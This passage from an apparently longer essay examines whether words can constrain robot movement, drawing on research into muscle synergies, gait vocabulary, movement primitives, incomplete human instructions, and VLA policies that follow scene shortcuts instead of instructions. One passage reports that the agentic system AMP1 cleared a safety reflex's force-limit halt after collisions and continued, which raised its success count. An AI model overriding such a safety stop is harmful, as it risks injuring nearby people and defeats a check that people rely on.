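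Anatomy couples some joints. The tendons of the muscle that bends the fingertips cross several joints, so it is difficult to bend only the last joint of a finger. *The neural origin of muscle synergies* describes Jason Kutch and Francisco Valero-Cuevas's experiments on cadavers and computer models. They showed that a task or a limb's mechanics can make muscles appear coupled even in a model that controls each muscle independently.

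Some evidence suggests that the brain also makes fingers move together. *Neural bases of hand synergies* (Santello, Baud-Bovy and Jörntell, 2013) describes experiments in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made people's fingers move in patterns similar to those they used when grasping imagined objects. The pulse acts through the same muscles and tendons as any other movement, so these experiments don't rule out an anatomical explanation. But how closely the fingers move together also depends on the task. When people type, two neighbouring fingers move together more closely if neither is striking a key, which tendons alone wouldn't explain.

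Dal Bello, Berger and colleagues (2026) note that people adapt to a new relation between their muscle activity and its result faster when they can recombine existing groupings than when they have to learn new ones. We would expect this if the groupings exist in the nervous system, but *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis* (2026) still describes basic motor modules as a hypothesis. Both causes probably contribute, and researchers don't yet know how much each one does.

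On either view, a robot doesn't have these patterns automatically. If they come from the human nervous system, a robot has them only if its developers build them in or it learns them by copying people. If they come from the task, a robot will show them once it performs the task well, which is what the instruction was meant to achieve.

### Words that follow the mechanics of walking

Walking and running come closer to being movements that words could select. As a person speeds up on a treadmill, they switch abruptly from a swinging gait, with one foot always on the ground, to a springy one. Stride length and the bend of the knees and elbows change together at the switch.

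In *Talking About Walking*, Malt and colleagues (2008) showed speakers of English, Japanese, Spanish and Dutch videos of a student on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes, and asked what she was doing. In all four languages, the division between walking and running words followed the mechanical break between the two gaits. Phelps and Duman (2012) recount in *Manipulating Manner* that speakers used walking words only at 4.5 miles an hour or less and running words only at 5.5 or more. "Run" therefore selects a coordinated set of joint movements without describing any of them.

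Phelps and Duman repeated the test with 30 English speakers and also played the videos 20% faster or slower, which changed the step rate but not the posture or stride length. With the treadmill at 6.5 miles an hour, 83% said the man was "jogging" in the slow version, 40% at normal speed and 5% in the fast version. But nobody said he was running when the treadmill was at 4.5 miles an hour, at any playback speed. The type of gait determined whether people chose a word for walking or one for running, and the step rate influenced which of those words they chose.

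They then tested 24 speakers of Rieserisch, a German dialect spoken around the Bavarian town of Nördlingen. Most of the verbs were used on only one side of the boundary, but "laufen", which can mean either walking or running, was an exception. Six people used it on both sides, 14 used it on one side only and four never used it. Some participants used it at every speed, and step rate had no apparent effect on its use. The same instruction could therefore allow both gaits when one speaker gives it and only one when another does. Phelps and Duman leave open whether speakers of standard German would respond the same way.

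So a natural break in movement makes it likely that a language will have separate words for the two sides, but some words may still cover both. A word for one side also covers a wide range of movements. "Walk" covered speeds from 2.5 to 4.5 miles an hour, and a person who wants her coffee carried across a room may find only part of that range acceptable.

Naming a movement is also easier than producing one, because the person in the video has already chosen the gait. Arm and hand movements may have fewer breaks of this kind. Verbs such as "put" and "move" seem to name results more than patterns of joints, which would fit Li and colleagues' finding that a robot arm's path gives little information about the verb.

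### Setting a movement's shape with a few numbers

Robot developers can impose a small number of dimensions on movement even if the body doesn't naturally have so few. In *Language Movement Primitives*, Dai, Christie and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose vision-language models control a robot arm by setting a small number of parameters. The models had no demonstrations of the tasks to learn from.

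The parameters belong to a dynamic movement primitive, a formula for a smooth movement from one point to another. A separate copy governs each direction of movement. If x is the height of the gripper, for example, then

T²ẍ = α(β(g − x) − Tẋ) + f

Here ẋ and ẍ are the velocity and acceleration, g is the target height, T sets how long the movement lasts, and α and β are positive constants. Without f, the equation describes a spring that pulls the gripper to the target and a damper that slows it down. The term f adds a push that shapes the path along the way:

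f = z · (w₁ψ₁ + … + w_Nψ_N) / (ψ₁ + … + ψ_N)

Each ψ is a bump that peaks at its own moment in the movement, and its weight w sets how strong the push is around that moment. The factor z stays near 1 for most of the movement and then falls towards 0, so the push fades and the spring brings the gripper to its target. For example, large weights on the early bumps for height lift the gripper over a vase before it comes down on the cup.

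Given "wipe the plate", one model looks at the scene and names the next step in a fixed form, such as grasping the sponge. A second model, GPT-5.2, receives a written explanation of how the weights affect the path. It then chooses weights for the three directions of movement, rotation about the vertical axis and the gripper. It also chooses a height and an angle relative to the object. With ten bumps for each of the five, there would be 50 weights, or 52 numbers in total for the whole step. A few seconds of joint commands contain hundreds.

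The arm attempted 31 tabletop tasks five times each, and an attempt counted as a success only if the arm completed every step without a collision. It succeeded 54% of the time on the first try. A method in which the language model writes code for a dense series of points along the path succeeded 35% of the time, and π0.5 succeeded 28% of the time after further training on five demonstrations of each task. When a person could correct the arm in words up to three times per step, with the scene reset before each new attempt, the arm's success rate rose to 65%.

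A small set of parameters wasn't enough to produce these results. When Dai and colleagues removed the stage that names the next step and allowed no corrections, success fell to 24%, even though the robot used the same kind of movement. It often handled irrelevant objects or tried to fit too much into a single movement. Splitting the task into steps seems to have mattered as much as simplifying the movements.

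Four of the tasks came in two versions, one of which had obstacles that the instruction didn't mention. Across the four, the average first-try success rate was 70% without obstacles and 35% with them. After corrections, it was 75% without obstacles and 80% with them. So the formula could usually produce a path around the obstacle, but the model often couldn't find it from the original instruction and image without a person's comments. The guarantee that the gripper will end at its target doesn't cover collisions along the way.

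### Requests that a reduced set of movements can't satisfy

The five quantities that the language model sets don't include tilting the gripper forwards or sideways. This omission is sensible for the tasks Dai and colleagues chose, which an arm can do from above. But the model can't turn "pour the coffee" into a tilt, however clearly a person explains pouring. Dai and colleagues expect that adding degrees of freedom would make it harder for language models to reason about the movement.

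The arm never managed to draw a five-pointed star or a circle, even after three corrections, although the five quantities seem to allow both. The method that writes code for points along the path did worse overall but drew both shapes every time. Dai and colleagues don't explain the arm's failures. Smooth bumps are badly suited to the sharp corners of a star, which may explain that failure, but a circle has no corners, and the arm wiped a plate in 80% of attempts. Both drawings may have failed because each movement has to end at a position defined by an object on the table, and a drawing has no such object.

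In *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies*, Malhotra, Chong and colleagues (2025) apply principal component analysis to whole-body movement. Their system, SynSculptor, extracts patterns of joint velocity from more than three hours of recorded human movement and uses them to control a simulated humanoid. In eight styles of dance, all performed by one dancer, three components accounted for more than 90% of the variance. A user can mix the patterns with sliders or start from a text description, which a separate model, MotionGPT, turns into movement.

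MotionGPT's raw movements made the humanoid's feet slip and its joints jitter. SynSculptor therefore replaces each one with the closest movement that its patterns allow. Apart from a separate treatment of the torso, the calculation is

q̇′ = SSᵀq̇

where q̇ is the list of joint velocities that MotionGPT produced, S is a matrix whose columns are the patterns, and q̇′ is what the humanoid receives. This reduced foot sliding by 20 to 35% on average across four kinds of movement, and the power needed for squats by up to 54%. Restricting movement to human patterns can therefore make some bad movements rarer, as someone who rejects premise 3 would hope. It doesn't ensure that the humanoid keeps its balance or makes proper contact with the ground, and Malhotra and colleagues say that a real two-legged robot would need additional controllers for that.

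The same calculation also alters good requests. In the two-finger example, suppose that a hand keeps only the first pattern, in which both fingers bend together. A person asks it to bend the index finger by 20 degrees and keep the middle finger still. The closest movement available bends both fingers by 10 degrees, so the index finger bends half as far as the person wanted and the middle finger moves when they asked for it to stay still. *Human motor learning dynamics in high-dimensional tasks* gives bending the thumb while straightening the fingers as a realistic example of a movement outside the usual patterns. This movement is easy to describe and most people can do it, but a hand restricted to those patterns can't.

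The calculation doesn't show that part of the request has been lost. A developer could measure how much of a movement the replacement removes and have the robot report when the amount is large. This would detect the problem with the index finger, but removing a small amount can matter too. If a robot reduced the two fingers that press with 20 newtons to their one pattern of variation, it could divide the force between them in any proportion but could never follow the instruction "press slightly harder".

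## What people leave out of instructions and what robots recover

A person who says "press slightly harder" expects the listener to know which object she means and how hard is too hard. Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that such inference from context doesn't make unacceptable movements rare. Whether the premise is true of a robot depends on how much speakers leave out and how much of that the robot can work out. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured both in simulated tasks from RoboLab.

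### Fifty people describe what they want

Fifty college students with no robotics experience watched videos of a simulated robot arm carrying out 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl and clearing away toys, without seeing any written instructions. For each video, they worked out what the robot's user had wanted and wrote what they would naturally say to ask another person for the same help, producing 750 instructions in total. Xu and Wu asked for instructions addressed to a person because people may give robots stiff, literal commands that suit what they imagine robots can do.

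Xu and Wu then compared each instruction with a list of the events in the video. An event is one change to one object, and it has three components: the action, the object, and the destination or final state. An instruction may state a component directly, state it in a way that the listener has to resolve by looking at the scene, or leave it out. A task with K events has 3K components, which gives three measures:

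- Coverage is the share of the 3K components that the instruction states in any form.
- Groundedness is the share that it states directly.
- Decomposition is the number of separate manipulations that the instruction mentions, divided by K.

Suppose a banana, an apple and an orange have to go into a blue bowl, and someone says "put the fruit away". The task has three events, each with an action, an object and a destination, which makes nine components. The instruction states all three actions directly. It also covers the three objects, but the listener has to look at the table to see what "the fruit" includes. It leaves out the three destinations. Coverage is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, and groundedness is 3/9, or 0.33. The sentence mentions one manipulation for three events, so decomposition is 1/3, or 0.33. Adding "in the blue bowl" would raise coverage to 1.00 and groundedness to 0.67, but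 decomposition would stay the same.

As the tasks grew, people wrote somewhat more and left much more to the listener:

| Events in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The longest tasks needed at least three times as many events as the shortest, but their instructions had only 74% more words. A decomposition of 0.21 means about one phrase for every five events.

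People shortened instructions differently depending on the task. They listed events one by one in 63% of instructions when no single rule covered the events, but in only 12% when a rule such as "put every black object in the bin" did. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as clearing a surface, 55% of instructions gave the purpose instead of an action or a result.

A short instruction can be precise. To a listener who can see the table, "put the black things in the bin" picks out the same events as a list of the black things, and the speaker can't leave one out by mistake. Low groundedness and decomposition therefore show that the speaker has left work to the listener, not that she has left the outcome undecided. Coverage comes closer to measuring what is undecided, although an unstated destination may still be obvious if there is only one bin.

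The students also never saw a listener get anything wrong. People who live with a robot would probably learn to specify whatever it tends to miss, so these figures describe people's early requests better than their later ones.

### Which omissions cost a robot most

Xu and Wu next ran all 120 RoboLab tasks with different wordings, ten times per wording, keeping the scene, goal and time limit the same. They tested π0.5, its older relative π0-FAST, and the world-action model Cosmos3-Edge. All three had been trained on DROID's recordings.

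A language model wrote the instructions, following the forms people had used in the first study. Twenty other people tried to tell its sentences from human ones and were right 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. For comparison, Xu and Wu wrote a full version of each instruction that stated every action, object and destination in phrases common in DROID, such as "pick up the banana and place it in the bowl".

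| Wording | π0.5 | Cosmos3-Edge | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 38.0% | 33.0% | 22.0% |
| Objects and destinations described, to be found in the scene | 35.2% | 31.0% | 18.9% |
| Outcome given instead of the action | 33.5% | 29.0% | 18.7% |
| Objects and destinations left out | 26.9% | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| Intent given instead of the action | 22.8% | 19.5% | 11.4% |

π0.5 lost only 2.8 points when it had to resolve references such as "the yellow fruit" from the scene, and 4.5 points when the instruction named only the outcome, as in "the banana should be in the bowl". It lost 11.1 points when the references were missing and 15.2 when the instruction gave only the intent, as in "I want to clear the table". The other two policies lost less or more in total, but the wordings came in the same order.

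Performance drops only slightly when the action is missing, probably in part because of the choice of tasks. RoboLab consists of pick-and-place tasks, so a robot that knows the object and destination can hardly choose the wrong action. In a kitchen, a person might want a robot to carry a jug, pour from it or rinse it, so a missing verb could matter much more.

Combining several events into one phrase also lowered success. On the 56 tasks with more than one event, π0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time when the instruction listed every event, 15.9% when it grouped several objects under one verb, and 13.1% when it used a collective phrase such as "all the yellow objects". (A few of the 56 tasks don't allow the last two wordings, so the sets differ slightly.) Xu and Wu estimate that each event the wording doesn't separate lowers success by 4.4 to 5.2 points, depending on the policy. A missing component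 lowers it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, and one that the robot has to find in the scene lowers it by 1.0 to 1.6.

People shorten instructions in ways that these robots handle badly. For tasks with an obvious purpose, most of the students' instructions stated the intent, most used a collective phrase, and most referred to objects in a way that depended on the scene. When Xu and Wu combined all three in one instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 4.3% of runs on tasks with several events.

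Some of this apparent inference may be habit, though. Even when the wording conveyed an intent but stated no action, object or destination, π0.5 succeeded in 18.8% of runs across the 120 tasks, about half its rate when all three were stated. A robot that sees a banana beside a bowl may often put the banana in the bowl regardless of the instruction, and only a test that asks for a different target in the same scene can show whether it does.

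### Why complete information isn't sufficient

π0.5 still failed in 62% of runs when the commands stated everything. To find out why, Xu and Wu kept the full commands for the tasks with several events and changed only how the robot received them. The policy got either all the commands at the start or one at a time, with the next command sent when the simulator registered the event as complete or its time ran out. Both versions allowed the same total time. Giving commands one at a time raised π0-FAST's success from 8.2% to 19.5%, and the other two policies also improved.

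In a third version, the arm opened its gripper and returned to its home pose before each new command, while the objects stayed where they were. Each reset took about four seconds, which didn't count against the policy's time limit. The resets added a further 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge.

The commands described the task equally completely in all three versions, so the changes would have made no difference if missing task information were the only cause of failure. But giving commands one at a time does add information, because each new command signals that the robot should move on, which a policy that sees only the current images may be unable to work out. The return to the home pose is clearer evidence, because the robot receives the same command at the same stage of the task and the main difference is the position of its arm.

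Xu and Wu attribute both gains to the training data. Most of the recordings pair a short command with a single event, so the robot has had little training on long lists of commands or on starting a new command with the arm wherever the last one left it. A person who gives such a robot a perfect list of steps may therefore get worse results than one who gives the first step and waits.

Other failures have even less to do with language. Yang and colleagues, who built RoboLab, kept the instructions the same while varying the conditions of two simple tasks with a banana, a cube and a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of runs when the objects started within 10 cm of their usual positions and in 62.5% when they could be up to 30 cm away. It succeeded in 60% when the camera on the robot's wrist was out of position.

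These failures of skill make it hard to judge how much the wording matters. π0.5 failed in 77.2% of runs when the instruction gave only the intent, and in 62.0% when it stated everything. By this measure, incomplete wording accounts for only about a fifth of the failures with intent-only instructions. But low skill hides the effect of wording, because no instruction can help with a task that the robot can't do. The success rate fell by 40%, from 38.0% with full instructions to 22.8% with only the intent, and this relative drop is the better guide to how much an incomplete instruction hurts a robot that has the necessary skill.

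### The language that robots learn from

Robots may need such explicit wording partly because they have learned from little else. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions in five collections that developers often use to train or test VLAs. In all five, fewer than 2% of the instructions are unique, compared with 39% of the sentences in SCOUT, a collection of spoken exchanges between people and robots. RT-1, a collection of kitchen tasks, has more than 3.7 million instructions but only 577 different ones, built from 49 words, none of which appear in "bring me the coffee".

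The percentages exaggerate the problem because developers record the same command many times to show the robot different ways of carrying it out. Each repetition lowers the share of unique instructions without removing any variety. The vocabulary and grammar are better evidence. RT-1's 49 words include none for speed, force or care. People in its recordings often tell the robot to pick a banana but never to move one. Across the collections, fewer than 1% of commands contain a negation, and conditions are similarly rare. A robot trained only on these recordings would have almost no practice with "don't squeeze the cup" or "if it's full, go slowly".

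Wanna and colleagues didn't test any robots, and they don't claim that narrow language causes failures. Their five collections don't include DROID, which has a much larger vocabulary. Yang and colleagues count 2,760 object words in DROID, although these include only 68 of the 99 in RoboLab's tasks. The policies that Xu and Wu tested also started from networks trained on web data, where words like "coffee" are common. A shortage of words is therefore unlikely to explain most of the losses. The form of the commands seems more important, since a robot can be trained on the words for every toy on the floor but on few requests that stand for five separate movements.

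### Vague requests and a more capable listener

RoboLab provides a default, a vague and a specific wording for each task. In one example, π0.5 took 8.9 seconds when told "take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds when told "take the bananas out". It never finished when told "empty the grey bin". Across the 120 tasks, its success rate fell from 28.0% with the default wording to 15.3% with the vague one.

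Yang and colleagues argue that a policy that has understood the task should do about equally well with either wording. This seems too strict for some pairs. For example, one task's default wording is "put the red hammer and black hammer in the left bin", and its vague wording is "sort some of the tools". Nobody could tell from the vague wording which tools to move or where to put them, so a robot could sensibly sort other tools and still fail. In such cases, the score falls because the instruction contains less information, and better inference couldn't fully make up for the loss.

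But such cases can account for only a small part of the drop, because vague wording barely affects a more capable agent. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, a system in which a general-purpose AI model controls the arm directly. The model looks at the camera images, writes and runs a short program that moves the arm, checks the result and continues. It has no demonstrations to learn from and no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. With the model Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of RoboLab runs with the default wording, 84.0% with vague wording and 87.1% with specific wording. FLUX 3 Action, a recent world-action model, fell from 42.9% with the default wording to 28.4% with vague wording.

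Most of RoboLab's vague instructions therefore contain enough information for a system that has broad knowledge and can check its own work. For completing simple tabletop tasks, premise 4 holds for π0.5 but not for AMP1. The result also held outside simulation. On a real arm, AMP1 used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, and succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 30 for π0.5. In a separate demonstration, AMP1 was told to put a yellow block in a bowl when no block was visible. It inferred that a mug might be hiding the block, moved the mug and found the block behind it.

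Success depends heavily on the choice of model. On RoboLab, the same system succeeded 82.8% of the time with Opus 5.5 and 51.6% with the weaker Haiku 5.5. Few other robots have come close to these results. On RoboLab's public leaderboard, which uses the default wording, NVIDIA listed AMP1 at 86.0% in early December 2026 and the best VLA at 49.2%.

AMP1's inference is slow. Its successful trials on the real arm took 280 seconds on average, 211 of which went to looking and reasoning rather than moving. That delay may be acceptable for tidying a shelf, but much of what people leave out of instructions concerns events that require an immediate response, such as a person stepping backwards into the robot's path.

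### Requirements that a success rate doesn't count

AMP1 also sometimes failed when the instruction left out something the test required. In LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, some instructions don't specify which side of the stove counts as the front or how far a drawer must open. A robot can't work out by reasoning about kitchens how many centimetres a particular person or test counts as open. In almost all its failures on the group of tasks that vary the goal, AMP1 stopped because it judged the task complete. People who reviewed the failures found that a person might have interpreted the instructions the same way. A rival system did better on these tasks, but its VLA had been trained on demonstrations that pass the test, so it had already learned the test's conventions.

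In another case, a simulated robot had to pick up a Mahjong tile and stand it at the end of a row. The instruction didn't say that the tile must be the right way up, although the neighbouring tiles showed which way that was. A version of AMP1 with a memory succeeded in only 10% of new layouts at first. It then practised, learning only whether each attempt had passed. By comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, it worked out the rule about the tile, which it hadn't picked up from the neighbouring tiles alone, and another rule about when to open its gripper. After that, it succeeded every time.

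Both requirements concern the result, which a test can check at the end. Xu and Wu's measures also cover only the action, the object and the destination, and Xu and Wu scored only success and partial progress. "Pick up the coffee and put it on the table" would score 1.00 on coverage, groundedness and decomposition, although it doesn't mention speed, tilt, grip or the child on the floor. Even their fully stated commands therefore leave the manner of the movement to the robot's defaults. As in LIBERO, a careless run can still count as a success. In one such run in RoboLab, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake.

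Telling these policies how to do a task may not help much. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. It finds that current VLAs don't reliably follow the second kind, even when designed to follow task instructions more robustly.

AMP1's high success rate on the real arm includes trials with rough contact. The arm collided with the table, the walls of the bin and itself, mostly because of errors in the cameras' calibration and in the simplified model of the robot's shape. A safety reflex halts the arm when it detects too much force, but AMP1 could clear the error and continue. In a separate set of trials that ended at the first halt, it succeeded 94 times out of 108, compared with 104 when it could continue. On the task of packing canned food into a bin,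 its successes fell from nine out of nine to three. A can that reaches the bin after a collision counts as a success, even though the same collision could injure someone whose hand was resting on the edge.

AMP1 does sometimes handle objects gently without being told to. In about 20% of its simulated RoboLab runs with Opus 5.5, it lowered an object almost to the surface before letting go. When it put down a long object such as a keyboard, it sometimes rested one end on the table, then lowered the other. Bagherieh and colleagues didn't measure how often its movements would be gentle enough for carrying a full cup or working near people, so premise 4 could still be true of AMP1 for such tasks.

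## Whether robot policies act on the words they are given

If a robot puts the banana in the bowl no matter what it is told to do, instructions don't constrain it. In 2026, several research groups tested for this behaviour by changing the instruction and keeping the scene the same.

### How a scene can replace the instruction

Developers often record demonstrations by arranging a scene and having an operator repeat one task in it many times. An image of the scene is then enough to predict the movement. Suppose 100 recordings show a counter with a cup and a sponge on it. The operator wipes the counter in 98 of them and picks up the cup in the other two. A policy that ignores the instructions and always wipes the counter gets 98 recordings right, so learning what "cup" means would improve its training performance only slightly. Once the policy has the image, the instruction adds only 0.14 bits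 of information on average, compared with one bit if the two tasks were equally common.

*LangForce* expresses the problem with Bayes' rule:

π(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o) × p(ℓ | a, o) / p(ℓ | o)

The first term, p(a | o), is how likely a movement is given the scene alone. The fraction measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement too. If every scene comes with a single task, the scene already reveals the instruction and the fraction is 1. The policy then equals p(a | o), which doesn't depend on the words. Researchers call this a scene shortcut or vision shortcut.

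LangForce tested how much a policy can do this way by training one on images alone. On 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of network trained with instructions. With 1,200 trials for each policy, a gap that small could be chance. In the LIBERO group that varies the object, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the one trained with them.

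These results show that the tasks didn't require words, but a policy that received words in training might still use them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took policies trained with instructions and deleted the instruction at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for the older π0. The drops are hard to interpret because a missing instruction is unfamiliar input, which could disrupt even a network that had never learned what the words meant.

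### Asking for something else in the same scene

A counterfactual instruction avoids this difficulty because it is an ordinary request that the robot could carry out. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 of them for LIBERO scenes and called the collection LIBERO-CF. Some name an object that had only been part of the background. Others name a different grocery item or an object that wasn't in the fine-tuning data, or require several steps in a row. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot finished the task, and how often it carried out the scene's old task instead.

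π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It completed the old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the old one in 78.6%.

Lack of skill explains only some of these failures. In one group of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robots were used to picking up and repeated the same instructions. The average success rate of the three policies doubled, from 20% to 40%, so the robots could evidently do many of the tasks they had failed.

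In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the object named in the instruction. They used ten LIBERO scenes, each with six groceries and a basket. For example, they replaced "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" with the same sentence about the milk. Every requested object was visible, within reach and present in the training data. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They then tested the two VLAs on real robots, with six layouts of six objects.

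| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Picking one of the six objects at random would have been right 17% of the time, so every policy did worse than chance. They usually completed the original task instead of the requested one. On the real robots, GR00T N1.7 completed the original task in 90.8% of trials and the requested one in 3.3%, while π0.5 did so in 74.2% and 5.8%. Training a network to predict what the robot will observe next evidently doesn't prevent the problem, since the two world-action models were among the least likely to follow the new request.

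With the original instructions, the same four policies succeeded in at least 98% of simulated trials. Someone who tested them only by asking for the ketchup would have concluded that they follow instructions almost perfectly. Rewording the request for the milk wouldn't help, because it was already short, clear and in the form the policies were trained on.

### What happens to the requested word inside the network

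The new word might get lost before it can affect anything. Jiang and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple programs that try to recover a fact from a network's internal numbers. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on each combination of scene and request, and averaged the internal numbers at the positions of the instruction's words into a single list, h. For each object c, the probe computes

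score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

and picks the object with the highest score. Jiang and colleagues fitted the weights w_c and b_c on some of the combinations and tested them on others. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, before and after the policies' fine-tuning on these tasks.

This rules out the complete loss of the word from the layers they examined, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The list h comes from the positions of the instruction's own words, which include "milk", so it would be strange if "milk" couldn't be recovered from it. A network can retain the word without encoding where the milk is. Probes on the same positions also identified the scene almost perfectly. The instruction's wording doesn't determine the scene, so information from the image had reached those positions.

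The word also affects how the policy calculates the movement. Jiang and colleagues converted each network's intermediate predictions into commands, layer by layer, and measured how far a changed instruction shifted them. Random sentences shifted the commands most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, then the name of an absent object. They measured the size of each shift but not its direction, so the commands could change without bringing the arm any closer to the milk. They also used only one successful run for each policy.

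To produce a command, these networks combine information from image patches, words and joint readings, giving each a weight called attention. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed. The instruction accounted for 26 to 28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. In GR00T N1.7 it accounted for 12 to 23%. An instruction with a small share can still have a large effect, because the choice between two objects can depend on one word. On RoboTwin, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%.

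Researchers can also trace attention from an object's name to see which part of the image it lands on. In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, and π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce. That example may exaggerate how poorly π0.5 connects names with objects. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5's attention goes to the right part of the image for some objects, such as soup and butter, but not for BBQ sauce.

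π0.5 seems to start relying on the scene rather than the instruction during fine-tuning. Before the model was trained on LIBERO, its internal activations for different instructions clustered by requested object. After fine-tuning, those in the middle layers clustered by scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the failures, but it is what one would expect if training on one task per scene had taught the network to rely on the scene.

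### Scenes that leave the task open

In the ten tasks of LIBERO's goal group, only the instruction specifies whether the bowl goes in the drawer or on the stove. LangForce reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for one trained with them. A robot that always did the same task would succeed about 10% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues gave their four policies sentences built at random from lists of words, like "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano." In the goal group, success fell from about 97% to between 4% and 12%. In the group where each scene has its own target object, success with similar nonsense was between 49% and 87%. Each policy had the same weights in both tests, so the design of these networks doesn't prevent words from controlling the arm. Words control it much more when the scene doesn't determine the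 task.

Whether a policy acts on its instruction depends on whether the scene alone was enough to determine the task during training. If every recording of a table with six groceries ends with the ketchup in the basket, the policy can infer the task from the table, even though a person might ask for any of the six items.

Results on the goal group still don't show that the policies understand their instructions, because a policy only has to distinguish ten familiar sentences. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the names of objects with random nouns, π0.5 succeeded in 81.5% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 75.2%. The remaining words, which included the verb and some unreplaced nouns such as "stove", were often enough to identify the task. The two world-action models depended more on the nouns and fell to 49.0% and 61.4%.

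A policy can also respond to a familiar instruction with a familiar movement that no longer suits the scene. Zhang and colleagues tested policies on a version of the goal tasks in which the requested object had been moved. OpenVLA-OFT normally succeeds in about 98% of the goal tasks, but with the object moved it succeeded in none, and π0.5 succeeded in 33.2%.

### Words that trigger a remembered movement

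*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task that isolates this behaviour. The robot must pick up one of two objects, one above the other. The instruction identifies the target by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The policies had encountered both objects and both positions in training, but the test used new combinations of instructions and arrangements.

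GR00T N1.6, the predecessor of N1.7, chose the correct object in 100% of trials when the instruction used position words, but in only 5% when it used colour words. A robot that ignored colour would be right about half the time, so the colour word was reliably sending the arm in the wrong direction. In training, "red" had been paired with reaching down, and the arm still reached down in the test, where the red object was on top.

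The same habit could explain the perfect score for positions. A robot can obey "bottom" by reaching down without checking what is there, so this score is no better evidence that GR00T N1.6 connects words with what it sees.

Of the other two policies, Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object whatever the instruction, so it scored 100% for "top" and 30% for "bottom". π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped moving early on. This was a single task with two objects, so it shows that such a shortcut can occur but not how common it is.

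Policies can also follow the order of steps they learned in training instead of the order in the instruction. In another task from the same work, the policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. They succeeded in 40 to 75% of trials with these sequences, but in only 0 to 15% when the instruction asked for fries and then a drink, typically because they reached for the burger first.

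Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs for both habits by requesting a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA took the scene shortcut and went to the location of the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training, although it was now somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

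Jiang and colleagues explain π0.5's failures differently. They found that it goes for the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. If the ketchup now stands where the milk stood in training, a robot that picks up the ketchup when asked for milk could be following either habit. Zhang and colleagues' comparison rests on only five pairs of scene and request, and π0.5 may well have both habits.

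To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeds, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network one at a time. In the version they tested, an instruction can influence movement by two routes. The network can use the words to mark the relevant part of the image for the action expert, or the action expert can use the words directly. In 200 trials where the requested object had moved, the intact policy reached it 29 times. The policy never reached the object when they blocked the route through the image, but reached it 64 times when they blocked the direct route.

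So the network was already using the image to find the object, but the direct route pulled the arm back to the old place. When the objects stood where they had in training, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. In that case both routes lead to the same place, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict. These experiments interfere with the network itself, so they are better evidence about causes than probes or attention maps.

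### Data and training as the cause

Someone who thinks instructions can be adequate may reply that the fault lies in the recordings and the training, which developers can change, rather than in language.

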